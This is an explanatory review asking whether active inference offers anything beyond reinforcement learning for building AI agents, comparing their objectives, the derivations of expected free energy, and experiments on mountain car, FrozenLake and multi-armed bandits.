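# Does active inference add anything over reinforcement learning for building AI agents?

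## What reinforcement learning and active inference each tell an agent to do

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive and act, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. In this theory, an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects and prefers, and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. In reinforcement learning (RL), the usual approach in computer science to choosing actions over time, the agent instead aims to collect as much reward, a numerical signal, as it can. Friston and two co-authors compared the two in 2009 using a simulated car that had to climb a hill, and researchers have since proposed active inference as a way to build robots and other artificial agents. Whether it helps engineers build better agents is a separate question from whether it describes the brain correctly. The theory could suggest a useful algorithm even if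 it is wrong about the brain, and if it is right, it might still be too slow to run on a robot.

An agent can succeed because of its objective (what it tries to bring about), its model of the world, or the algorithm it uses to learn and plan. Active inference usually includes proposals for all three, so when an active inference agent outperforms an RL agent, that alone doesn't show that its objective is the reason. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), most practical active inference agents rely on a learned world model, inference about hidden states and often explicit planning. RL agents can use all of these too.

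### Reinforcement learning

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, a comparison of the two frameworks that a journal published in 2021 and that counts Friston among its authors, take their definition of RL from the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto: learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The mapping is the agent's policy. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

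r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Model-free RL estimates a good policy directly from experience of which actions led to reward. Model-based RL learns how the environment responds to actions and uses that knowledge to work out a policy. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and planned by searching through possible futures in that model. Having a world model therefore distinguishes active inference from model-free RL, but not from RL in general.

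Both frameworks can describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At every step the environment is in a state that the agent cannot see. The agent's action changes the state, and the new state produces an observation, each with certain probabilities. For example, a robot that sees a door could be in any of several places that have doors (adapted from Murphy).

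The agent can keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and update it by Bayes' rule. It predicts the probability of each state after its last action, multiplies that by how likely the state makes the new observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the agent's model is correct, the belief state contains everything in its history that matters for acting well, and the best policy maps belief states to actions. In principle, then, RL already has an exact solution for acting under uncertainty, but Murphy calls computing it "wildly intractable", so practical systems approximate it.

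### Active inference

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that this has the same structure as a POMDP. They leave reward out of their definition but note that one can include it by treating it as part of what the agent observes.

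The agent uses the model to infer what is going on. The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. To compute it exactly the agent would have to sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is too much work in all but small problems. It keeps an approximate belief Q(x) about the hidden state x instead, and adjusts that belief to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

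F = KL(Q(x) || P(x|o)) − ln P(o)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. In practice, one computes F with an equivalent formula that does not need the exact posterior P(x|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

Suppose an object lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and a sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time. If the sensor reports "left", the surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that ignores the report and stays at even odds has a free energy of about 0.92. If it follows Bayes' rule and moves to 80% for left, its free energy drops to 0.69, which equals the surprise, its lower bound. Lowering free energy is thus a way to do approximate Bayesian inference, and machine learning uses it widely outside active inference.

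Active inference specifies an agent's goals through a prior preference, a probability distribution p̃(o) over observations that gives high probability to those the agent is supposed to seek. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows how to build one from a reward function R by making p̃(o) proportional to exp(R(o)), so that the log of the preference equals the reward plus a constant. In the FrozenLake grid world, for example, Sajid and colleagues gave success a log-preference of 4 and failure one of −4, so their agent's prior made success e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as failure. RL can also express goals as probabilities through control as inference, which conditions on the event that behaviour was optimal.

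To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a score called its expected free energy (EFE), where lower is better. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it, for a plan π and a single future step, in a form equivalent to

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x|o) || Q(x|π))]

Both averages are taken over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The average in the first term, E[ln p̃(o)], is the plan's pragmatic (or extrinsic) value, which is high when the plan leads to preferred observations. The average in the second is its epistemic value, or information gain. It measures how much the agent expects to learn by comparing the belief it would hold after the observation, Q(x|o), with the belief it would hold just before, Q(x|π). For a plan of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. Whether this formula follows from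 variational free energy is disputed, and Millidge and colleagues argue that it does not.

The agent then picks plans by a softmax of −G, which means with probability proportional to exp(−λG(π)). The number λ is the precision. At high precision the agent nearly always takes the plan with the lowest score, and at low precision it chooses almost at random. (In this literature "policy" usually means such a plan, a fixed sequence of actions, where in RL it means a rule for responding to whatever state or belief comes up.)

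### Looking or waiting

The object is again on the left or the right with equal probability. The agent can either "look", which reveals the side with certainty, or "wait", which reveals nothing. It prefers the three possible observations (left, right and nothing) equally, so each has p̃(o) = 1/3.

If the agent waits, it is certain to observe "nothing". The first term is −ln(1/3) = ln 3, and the information gain is zero because the agent's belief does not change, so G(wait) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If it looks, it sees left or right, and since both have preference 1/3, the first term is again ln 3. But its belief goes from even odds to certainty, an information gain of ln 2, so G(look) = ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41. At precision 1, the weights exp(−G) are 1/3 for waiting and 2/3 for looking, so the agent looks two times in three. At precision 2, it looks four times in five.

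An RL agent that gets the same reward for all three observations and has no further decisions to make has no reason to look. Advocates of active inference are referring to this difference when they say that exploration is built into the objective.

The literature often splits the same score into risk and ambiguity instead. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Suppose the look is replaced with a broken sensor that shows "left" or "right" at random. Its risk is the same as that of a real look, ln 3 − ln 2, but its ambiguity is ln 2, so its total score is ln 3, the same as for waiting. An agent that only sought varied observations would prefer the broken sensor to waiting.

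Information and preference are both measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), so they can be compared directly. If the agent prefers seeing nothing twice as strongly as each of the other two observations, the preferences are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both options then score ln 2, and the agent is indifferent. In terms of reward, a bonus of ln 2 (about 0.69) for staying idle exactly cancels the value of the information.

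*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) emphasizes this common unit, because RL methods that add an exploration bonus need someone to set its weight, whereas in EFE the weight on information gain is always 1. However, the designer still chooses the scale of the preferences. Multiplying the rewards in the last example by ten gives idleness a bonus of 6.9, and at precision 1 the agent then looks about once in 500 times. In RL, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but in active inference it has the same effect as lowering an exploration weight.

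Suppose the agent then guesses the side and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An RL agent that plans over belief states now has a reason to look. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average and an informed guess earns 1, so the agent will give up as much as 0.5 in reward to look. Cooper and Velasquez use a version of EFE that also plans ahead in this way. With rewards counted in nats, their agent would add the information gain of 0.69 and give up as much as 1.19, which is more than the reward for a correct guess. Wei describes the general problem that information gain can distract an agent from its task. The bonus is more useful to an agent that cannot plan far enough ahead to see how the information will help, and most agents cannot because exact planning is so hard.

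### The claimed advantages and the replies from RL

Sajid and colleagues name four things that active inference contributes compared with RL. It produces behaviour without any reward, lets agents learn their own preferences, gives a principled account of exploration, and makes uncertainty a natural part of belief updating. RL researchers have an answer to each, and Sajid and colleagues mention many of them.

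The look-or-wait agent already illustrates behaviour without reward. When all observations are equally preferred, the first term is the same for every plan, so the agent chooses by information gain alone. But RL has a large literature on intrinsic motivation, which Murphy's survey covers under the heading of reward-free RL. In these methods the agent generates its own rewards, for example for visiting states it has rarely seen or encountering things it predicts badly. Sajid and colleagues reply that such methods do not fit the definition of RL, because the bonus is a heuristic and there is no external reward to maximise. This seems to be a disagreement about what to call RL. An engineer who wants an agent to explore an empty building can add the bonus and run the usual algorithm.

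Reward functions are hard to write, and a badly written one can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, which is the case for letting an agent learn its preferences. Active inference can do this by putting a prior distribution over the preferences and updating it from experience. But the agent then learns to prefer whatever it often encounters. In one of the FrozenLake simulations, it came to prefer falling into holes. Sajid and colleagues count this as success by the theory's own standard, because the agent has settled into a consistent pattern of behaviour, but they grant that it is "clearly undesirable" if one wanted a particular task done. RL also has methods for learning rewards, but these try to recover what somebody else wants, which is closer to the problem an engineer faces. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and reward models, now routine for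 language models, infer one from human feedback.

Specifying an agent's preferences by hand involves the same kind of difficult choices as designing a reward function. Torresan and colleagues say researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how to do it. They compared four ways of setting preferences for an active inference agent in a grid world. Adding intermediate goals before the final one gave the best performance, but the agent learned less about how its environment worked.

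On exploration, Sajid and colleagues contrast information gain with two common RL methods, occasional random actions and novelty bonuses added by hand. The contrast with random action is fair, since a random agent looks no more often when looking would be informative, but the contrast with the rest of RL is weaker. Millidge and colleagues point out that RL researchers had regularly proposed information gain as a bonus, though usually with only an intuitive justification. And an agent that plans over belief states needs no bonus, because, as the guessing game shows, it seeks information whenever doing so raises its expected total reward. Active inference offers a particular bonus with a default weight, which could save an engineer some tuning. This benefit is modest, and experiments can test it.

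The claim about uncertainty rests on the fact that active inference scores beliefs, while much of RL assigns values to states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) argues that expected information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so there is no fixed mapping from observations to good plans for a conventional learner to acquire. That is true of a mapping from single observations, but planning in a POMDP uses a mapping from belief states, which change as the agent learns. Murphy describes a system called BetaZero that trains a neural network on features of the belief state and searches over future beliefs. Bayesian RL also tracks uncertainty about the environment's dynamics or the reward function.

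de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, a recent case for the framework by an electrical engineer, concedes that RL can represent uncertainty and support exploration. His complaint is that it often does so with additional components, each with its own objective, where active inference has one. He expects practical gains from this unity, among them robots that can act on their current beliefs when a deadline arrives and that degrade gracefully when a sensor fails. Those gains would come largely from the algorithm he proposes, which passes messages locally between the parts of a probabilistic model, and much less from the EFE. He also writes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated", with demonstrations so far only at small scale.

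## Mathematical comparisons of the two objectives

The two objectives are easiest to compare when RL, like active inference, is formulated as probabilistic inference. This formulation of RL is called control as inference, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives it in full.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

Levine starts with an environment whose state s the agent can see, and adds a variable O to every time step. O is 1 if behaviour at that step was optimal and 0 if it was not, and its probability depends on the reward:

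p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

This is only a probability if rewards are never positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures that without changing the problem. The agent then supposes that O was 1 at every step and infers which actions it took. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, a plan with a total reward of −1 is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as one with a total reward of −2.

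A policy that reproduces these probabilities maximises

E[Σ r(s, a)] + E[Σ H(π(·|s))]

where both sums run over the time steps and H is entropy, which measures how random the policy's choice of action is. RL researchers call this maximum entropy RL. Dividing the reward by a temperature α gives the entropy term a weight of α, and as α approaches zero the objective becomes ordinary expected reward.

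Plain conditioning can favor the worse action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average of −9, while a safe action always gives −3. The probability that O is 1 is about 0.10 for the gamble and 0.05 for the safe action, so an agent that assumes it succeeded infers that it probably gambled, and it gambles two times in three. Levine instead approximates the conditional distribution with one that keeps the environment's true dynamics, so that the agent can adjust only its own actions. This is variational inference, which active inference also uses for perception, and it restores the objective of reward plus entropy. Under this objective, the agent gambles about once in 400 decisions.

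*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) examines how the two frameworks still differ. Control as inference usually learns a policy for a visible state, while active inference scores fixed plans under a hidden one, but the researchers could rewrite each framework in the other's form. The difference they could not remove is where value enters the model. Control as inference keeps the agent's model of the world accurate and adds reward through the extra variable O, whereas active inference builds the goal into the model by replacing an accurate prediction of observations with the preferred distribution p̃(o).

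This choice gives the active inference agent a term for information gain, which control as inference lacks. Only the entropy term encourages exploration in control as inference, and it does so by making actions random. In the look-or-wait example, the active inference agent favours looking, but a control-as-inference agent looks half the time at any temperature because all observations are equally good.

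The same paper describes a variant of active inference that puts the goal in the likelihood p̃(o|x), the probability of an observation given the state, instead of in the distribution over observations. If the logarithm of that likelihood equals the reward, the variant's objective is the same as that of control as inference with a visible state, and it has no information gain term. Treating action as inference therefore doesn't by itself make an agent curious, because curiosity depends on which part of the model the designer biases. Since the objectives are so similar, an engineer can carry most algorithms from one framework to the other, and the mathematics gives little reason to expect a large practical gain from switching.

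### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues work out when an active inference agent acts as a perfect reward maximiser would. They assume that the agent knows the reward function R and the probabilities with which actions change the state, plans over a finite number of steps, and infers hidden states exactly. They also make its preferences proportional to exp(βR) and let β grow without limit, so that only the most rewarding states keep any probability.

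Under these conditions, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to be optimal only when it plans one step ahead. It scores action sequences fixed in advance, but over longer horizons the best action often depends on what happens along the way.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Before opening a door, the agent can look to find out where the prize is, but looking reduces its reward by 0.1. The plan "open the left door" earns 0.5 on average. The plan "look, then open the left door" earns 0.4, because a fixed plan opens the left door whatever the agent sees. When β is very large, the standard agent therefore opens a door without looking. The rule "look, then open the door with the prize" earns 0.9, but no fixed sequence of actions can express it.

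A recursive version called sophisticated inference fixes this. It works backwards from the last step and scores each action assuming the agent will respond to whatever it observes next with the best available action. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction, the classic method for exact planning, and so maximises reward over any finite horizon. If several actions tie on reward in a fully visible environment, the agent takes the one that keeps the widest range of future states open.

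The result shows that active inference can match an ideal RL planner, but it does so by running an algorithm that RL already has, in a limit where the information term only breaks ties. Da Costa and colleagues add that the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally infer states exactly, so the reward it collects in practice depends on how good its approximations are.

### Where the expected free energy comes from

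The EFE needs its own justification if it is to offer something beyond reward. The traditional justification starts from the free energy principle, Friston's claim that any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy. The argument is that such an agent must expect to choose plans that minimise its future free energy, because if it expected otherwise, it would act on that expectation and so would not minimise free energy. Since the agent has not yet seen the future observations, it has to average over the ones it predicts, and the result is supposed to be the EFE.

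Millidge and colleagues, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object to the last step. They want a free energy for the future to keep two properties of the ordinary one: it should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its generative model, and it should never be less than the surprise. The quantity they derive, the Free Energy of the Future (FEF), has both. For a single future step,

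FEF(π) = E[ln Q(x|o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(x|π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The FEF contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, Q(x|o), where the EFE contains the belief it would hold just before, Q(x|π). Subtracting one line from the other leaves the average of ln Q(x|o) − ln Q(x|π), which is the information gain, so

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

On this account, the EFE rewards exploration because its definition subtracts the information gain, not because the agent must minimise free energy. The subtraction also means that the EFE is no longer an upper bound on the expected surprise, −E[ln p̃(o)]. If inference is accurate, the EFE lies below the expected surprise, so an agent can lower the EFE by gaining information without making preferred observations any more likely.

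Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the FEF discourages exploration. They split it into two parts:

FEF(π) = −E[ln p̃(o|x)] + information gain

The first part, the accuracy part, is low when the state predicts the observation accurately. The information gain now has a plus sign, so it would penalise looking if the accuracy part stayed fixed, but in the look-or-wait example the accuracy part changes. For waiting, the accuracy part is ln 3 and the information gain is zero. For looking, the information gain is ln 2, but the accuracy part falls to ln 3 − ln 2, because a state that an observation reveals also predicts that observation well. Both actions therefore score ln 3. In general, with exact inference and the paper's factorisation p̃(o, x) = p̃(o)Q(x|o), the beliefs cancel and the FEF is just −E[ln p̃(o)], so an FEF agent is indifferent to information. It would avoid looking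 if the designer fixed p̃(o|x) at the same value for every state and observation, since looking would then score ln 2 higher than waiting. The main criticism still holds, because an agent that is indifferent to information has no more reason to look than to wait.

As a replacement they propose the Free Energy of the Expected Future (FEEF), the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires:

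FEEF(π) = KL(Q(o, x|π) || p̃(o, x))

It includes the information gain, and once an observation has arrived it reduces to variational free energy, so an agent could use one objective for both perceiving and planning. Its drawback is that, under the same assumptions as before, it equals the risk part of the EFE without the ambiguity part. Millidge and colleagues describe the missing ambiguity term as an extra drive to explore, but without that term an agent would value reading the broken sensor as much as making a real observation.

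*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge's 2021 doctoral thesis, divides such objectives into "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. An evidence objective scores how probable the outcomes are under the agent's preferences, and a divergence objective scores how closely the predicted distribution matches the preferred one. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B by 60% to 40% and can bring about either. Under an evidence objective it always picks A, as a reward maximiser would, but under a divergence objective it aims for A 60% of the time. The divergence objective therefore gives value to variety in outcomes, and information gain is part of that variety. Which objective is better depends on the task.

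### Information for its own sake and information for reward

As in the guessing game, an RL agent that plans over belief states will accept a penalty of up to 0.5 to look behind the doors, even with no bonus for looking. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information, as Ronald Howard defined it in 1966. It depends entirely on how the agent can use what it learns.

Wei uses this idea to measure how far an EFE agent falls short of the best possible RL agent. The standard EFE agent plans as if it will never update its beliefs on future observations, so it misses the value of information. The information gain in its score makes up for part of this loss, and how much depends on the case. The table compares three things the agent could learn before it opens a door.

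| What the agent can learn | Most a reward maximiser pays | Information gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prize is, with certainty | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Where the prize is, from a sensor that is right 80% of the time | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| The result of a coin toss unrelated to the prize | 0 | 0.69 |

If one unit of reward counts as one nat, the standard EFE agent would give up at most the amount of reward in the last column. This is too much for certainty and too little for the sensor. The agent would also give up 0.69 to learn about the coin, provided the coin is among the hidden states in its model. Multiplying the rewards by about 1.4 corrects the amount for certainty but makes the amount for the sensor even smaller. The designer can keep the agent from pursuing the coin by leaving it out of the model, but has to know beforehand that the coin is irrelevant.

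Wei also proves an upper limit on how much less reward the EFE agent can earn than the best RL agent. With discount factor γ and rewards of size at most 1, the part of the limit due to missing information is proportional to γ/(1−γ)² for an agent that ignores the value of information, and to γ/(1−γ)² − 1/(1−γ) for the EFE agent. The bonus lowers this factor from 90 to 80 at γ = 0.9, but only from 9,900 to 9,800, or about 1%, at γ = 0.99. The limits describe worst cases, so a smaller limit does not guarantee better performance.

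The proof also needs strong assumptions. The preferences must be scaled so that reward outweighs information. The EFE agent's choices must be at least as close to the best agent's, by a particular technical measure, as the choices of the agent without the bonus. Every step must also yield at least 2 nats of information, roughly the amount needed to single out one of seven equally likely possibilities. A perfect look behind the doors yields only 0.69 nats, so the theorem does not cover even that example.

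POMDP researchers have long used similar shortcuts. Wei cites a method from 1996 that switches between pursuing reward and reducing uncertainty depending on how uncertain the current belief is. But sophisticated inference already plans for future observations, so its information bonus has nothing to compensate for.

Defenders of the EFE can reply that reward is the wrong standard. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes the EFE as Bayes-optimal in the senses used in decision theory, which maximises expected utility, and experimental design, which maximises expected information. Each sense applies to the EFE with one of its terms removed. The sum is optimal for a designer who wants both reward and information, weighted as the EFE weights them, such as one who sends a robot to map a building while it makes deliveries. This argument gives no reason to use the EFE if the designer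 only wants the deliveries.

### A derivation from variational free energy

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) give the strongest answer to the charge that the EFE is arbitrary. They keep variational free energy as the objective and change the generative model, multiplying it by the preferences and three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. One favours plans that could lead to many different states, another favours states that produce predictable observations, and the last favours observations that teach the agent about unknown parameters of its model. They prove that the free energy of this enlarged model equals, up to a constant, the average EFE of the agent's plans plus a complexity term that penalises moving the agent's beliefs away from the original model.

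This answers the complaint that an EFE agent needs one objective for perceiving and another for planning. It does not show that an agent that minimises free energy has to be curious. The drive to seek information now comes from the model, but the designer still has to put it there by adding epistemic priors, which the authors chose to produce the EFE. Without them, the same procedure gives KL control, an established method with no such drive. The epistemic priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is adjusting, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins.

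The unification is also incomplete. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to agents that learn more of their model, and adds a correction at each step for planning over policies. The correction cancels the reward that variational free energy alone gives to random action.

An older defence of expected free energy (EFE) derives it from the physics of systems that maintain a steady state. According to Wei, this derivation requires future actions and observations to have matching entropy, and nobody has established whether real environments meet this condition.

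Nuijten and colleagues also tested what the epistemic priors contribute, using a T-shaped maze in which a cue reveals which arm holds the reward. Over 200 runs, the agent with the priors always visited the cue and found the reward, while two versions without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. They conclude that the priors are both necessary and sufficient for seeking information. The experiment supports "sufficient" but not "necessary", because neither version without the priors planned over belief states, and an RL agent that did would also visit the cue.

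In a second maze, where moves could fail at random, the standard EFE agent visited the cue in only 66% of runs and earned 0.56 on average. Sophisticated inference always visited it and earned 0.96. Da Costa and colleagues' result would predict a gap in this direction. The last test was DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of runs and took about 31 steps on average. A version with the correction for planning but no epistemic priors also succeeded in 89% of runs and took about 27 steps. Nuijten and colleagues say the success rates were equal because the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it has no separate cue to seek out.

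## Small simulations that compare the two kinds of agent

### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in RL. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, set out to solve it without any reward.

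They first specified where the car should end up, as a probability distribution over positions and velocities centred on the parking spot. Then they added an artificial force to the simulated landscape and adjusted it until it carried the car to that spot. The agent spent 16 short trials in this landscape with its own actions switched off. Random pushes knocked the car away, the artificial force brought it back, and the agent learned to expect this motion.

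For the test, the researchers removed the artificial force and let the agent act. The agent still expected the car to move as it had in training, and it used the engine to cancel any difference between the expected and sensed motion. The car backed up the opposite slope, climbed the hill and stayed there.

The paper presents example trajectories instead of scores. When the researchers added an unexpected wind, the car followed nearly the same path because the agent's actions countered it. When they made the agent less confident in its expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then got stuck in a cycle at the bottom, and finally failed to overcome gravity. They ran no RL agent, so the experiment doesn't show which approach learns faster or parks more reliably.

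The agent received no reward, but the desired distribution specified the goal as a reward function would. The artificial force depended on the car's position and velocity and was subject to the same limit as the engine, so it was already a policy in the RL sense. The agent learned to reproduce it, much as a robot can learn from demonstrations. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that one could say "we have done all the hard work" by creating the training landscape, and that it contains an implicit cost function. They reply that the desired states belong to the experimenters, and that the agent only has to learn a model of what it senses. But an engineer using this method would still have to find the policy first.

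This early version of active inference also had no EFE. The agent used gradient descent to reduce the free energy of its current sensations, without comparing plans or valuing information. Its success is therefore not evidence for the exploration term that advocates now emphasise.

### FrozenLake with a moving goal

Sajid and colleagues ran RL agents alongside active inference agents in a version of FrozenLake, a 3×3 grid with a goal on one of two squares and a hole on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves, and the agent scores 100 if it reached the goal. Each agent played 200 runs of 500 episodes with the goal and hole fixed, and another 200 runs of the same length in which they swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

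One RL agent used Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action in each square. It took a random action with probability ε, which was either fixed at 0.1 or fell from 1 to 0. The other, a Bayesian agent, kept probability distributions over the effects of each move and the location of the reward. It drew 50 possible environments from these distributions, solved each one and averaged the action values. Sajid and colleagues also ran an active inference agent with no preferences. The table gives the average scores.

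| Agent | Fixed goal | Moving goal |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian RL | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, ε falling from 1 to 0 | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Active inference and Bayesian RL performed about equally well with a fixed goal, but active inference did much better when the goal moved. After the first swap, the RL agents took about 40 episodes to recover, while the active inference agent took one. The active inference agent's average was about one point lower than with a fixed goal, a drop that five failures in 500 episodes would produce.

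The agents recovered differently because their models differed. The active inference agent's model had a hidden variable, the context, for which of two squares held the goal and which held the hole. After a single fall into the hole, the agent could infer that the two had swapped. The Bayesian RL agent instead counted how often it had found reward in each place, and its old counts outweighed the new evidence. If such an agent has found the goal on a square 100 times, for example, it needs about 100 failures there before its estimate falls to even odds. It therefore took longer to recover from later swaps than from earlier ones.

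The EFE added little in this task because the agent could only find the goal by stepping onto one of the two squares, which ended the episode. It had no way to check the goal's location first. A reward maximiser with the same hidden variable would also try the other square after a fall. The experiment therefore shows how easily one can mistake a better model for a better objective. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian RL agent with explicit beliefs about the context might match their agent, and they say the context variable turned a learning problem into a planning problem.

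Their second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. They returned to the fixed goal and gave the active inference agent preferences that matched the RL agents' rewards. In all four settings that rewarded reaching the goal, Bayesian RL scored slightly higher than active inference, by no more than half a point. When the only incentive was a penalty for the hole, both agents avoided the two uncertain squares until time ran out and scored zero.

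With no rewards or preferences, the active inference agent reached the goal in 44% of episodes and the Bayesian RL agent in 40%, while the Q-learning agent went in circles. Sajid and colleagues argue that a reward-based scheme cannot produce meaningful behaviour in this situation. It isn't clear from the scores whether the Bayesian RL agent was exploring or wandering at random, but they are little evidence that active inference did anything different.

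### Agents that learn what to prefer

Sajid and colleagues also argue that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards, because the agent can learn its preferences. The agents that came to prefer the hole are a test of this claim. An agent that falls into the hole stays there and keeps observing the same outcome, so it quickly builds up a preference for it. Agents that repeatedly reached the goal came to prefer it by the same process.

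In another set of runs, the agent learned about the grid and its own preferences together. At first it explored the grid out of curiosity, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

The designer cannot misspecify a reward in these runs, but only because the agent has no information about what the designer wants. Its preferences depend on its early experience. An engineer who needs the agent to reach the goal must either arrange that experience or set the preferences by hand, and both can go wrong. Torresan and colleagues found in their own 3×3 grid that the best way to set preferences by hand depended on whether the agent had intermediate goals. Soft goals, which leave some preference for other squares, worked better when the agent had only a final goal, but hard goals worked better when it also had intermediate ones.

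Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended preference learning to neural networks and larger environments in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. Their agents settled into a small part of an unchanging FrozenLake grid, but kept exploring when the layout changed often. They note that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, citing kleptomania as an example. They add that Bayesian RL agents could easily use the same mechanism, so either framework can use preference learning.

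### Bandits with a shared learning rule

A fairer test of an objective gives all the agents the same beliefs and changes only how they choose actions. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) did this with a problem like a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out with an unknown probability, and the agent has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always playing the best arm. Choices do not affect later options, so the problem tests exploration without requiring planning.

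The rivals were two strong bandit algorithms. Bayesian UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and its optimism increases over time. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random estimate for each arm from the agent's beliefs, raises it to the average if it is lower, and picks the highest. The active inference agent picked the arm with the highest value of

2λμ + 1/(2n)

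where μ is the arm's estimated probability of paying out, n is roughly the number of times the agent has tried it, and λ sets the strength of the preference for winning. The second term approximates the information gain.

When the payout probabilities never changed, active inference did better than the other algorithms at first and worse later. With ten arms, it stayed ahead for about 10,000 trials. After that, its average regret grew faster than theirs because some of the simulated agents had settled on the wrong arm.

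This can happen because the bonus shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimate of an arm's payout probability. Marković and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in this test, which makes the bonus worth 2.5/n in units of payout probability after n tries of an arm. The typical error for an arm that pays half the time is 0.5/√n. The two are equal after 25 tries, but after 100 tries the bonus is 0.025 and the error is 0.05, and after 10,000 tries the bonus is a twentieth of the error. If the best arm has an unlucky run, the bonus may be too small to bring the agent back to it. Bayesian UCB eventually returns to a neglected arm because its optimistic estimate of that arm's payout keeps rising, whereas the active inference bonus for an arm stays the same until the agent tries it again.

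*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that this problem extends to tasks that need planning. It compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, an RL algorithm that also uses optimistic estimates, and gives both the same beliefs about the environment. An agent that adds information gain to its scores with a fixed weight and always takes the highest-scoring action has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action in some problems with only four states, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

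Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible future rewards fixes this. For a fixed reward function, the corrected agent's guarantee is still no better than Bayes-UCBVI's. The corrected agent has an advantage when someone chooses new goals after seeing its data, because its bonus is large enough for every possible goal at once, but some RL methods already have bonuses with this property.

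*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result for agents that choose one experiment at a time to optimise an unknown function. It proves an upper limit on the regret of an agent that minimises EFE, provided the agent puts enough weight on information gain. The required weight depends on the ratio of expected cost to information gain, so it can rise as the agent has less left to learn. The proof therefore does not cover every agent that keeps the default weight of 1.

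Active inference did better when the best arm could change. Marković and colleagues moved the best arm with a probability between 0.5% and 4% on each trial. When the gap between the best arm and the rest stayed constant, active inference had lower regret than both alternatives in every condition, although its advantage shrank as the task got harder. When they instead drew new payout probabilities for all the arms at each change, its advantage grew with difficulty. In the easiest of these conditions, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate version of active inference and equalled the exact one. The shared learning rule gives old observations less weight when it detects a change. This restores the exploration bonus, so an agent is less likely to stay on the wrong arm for long.

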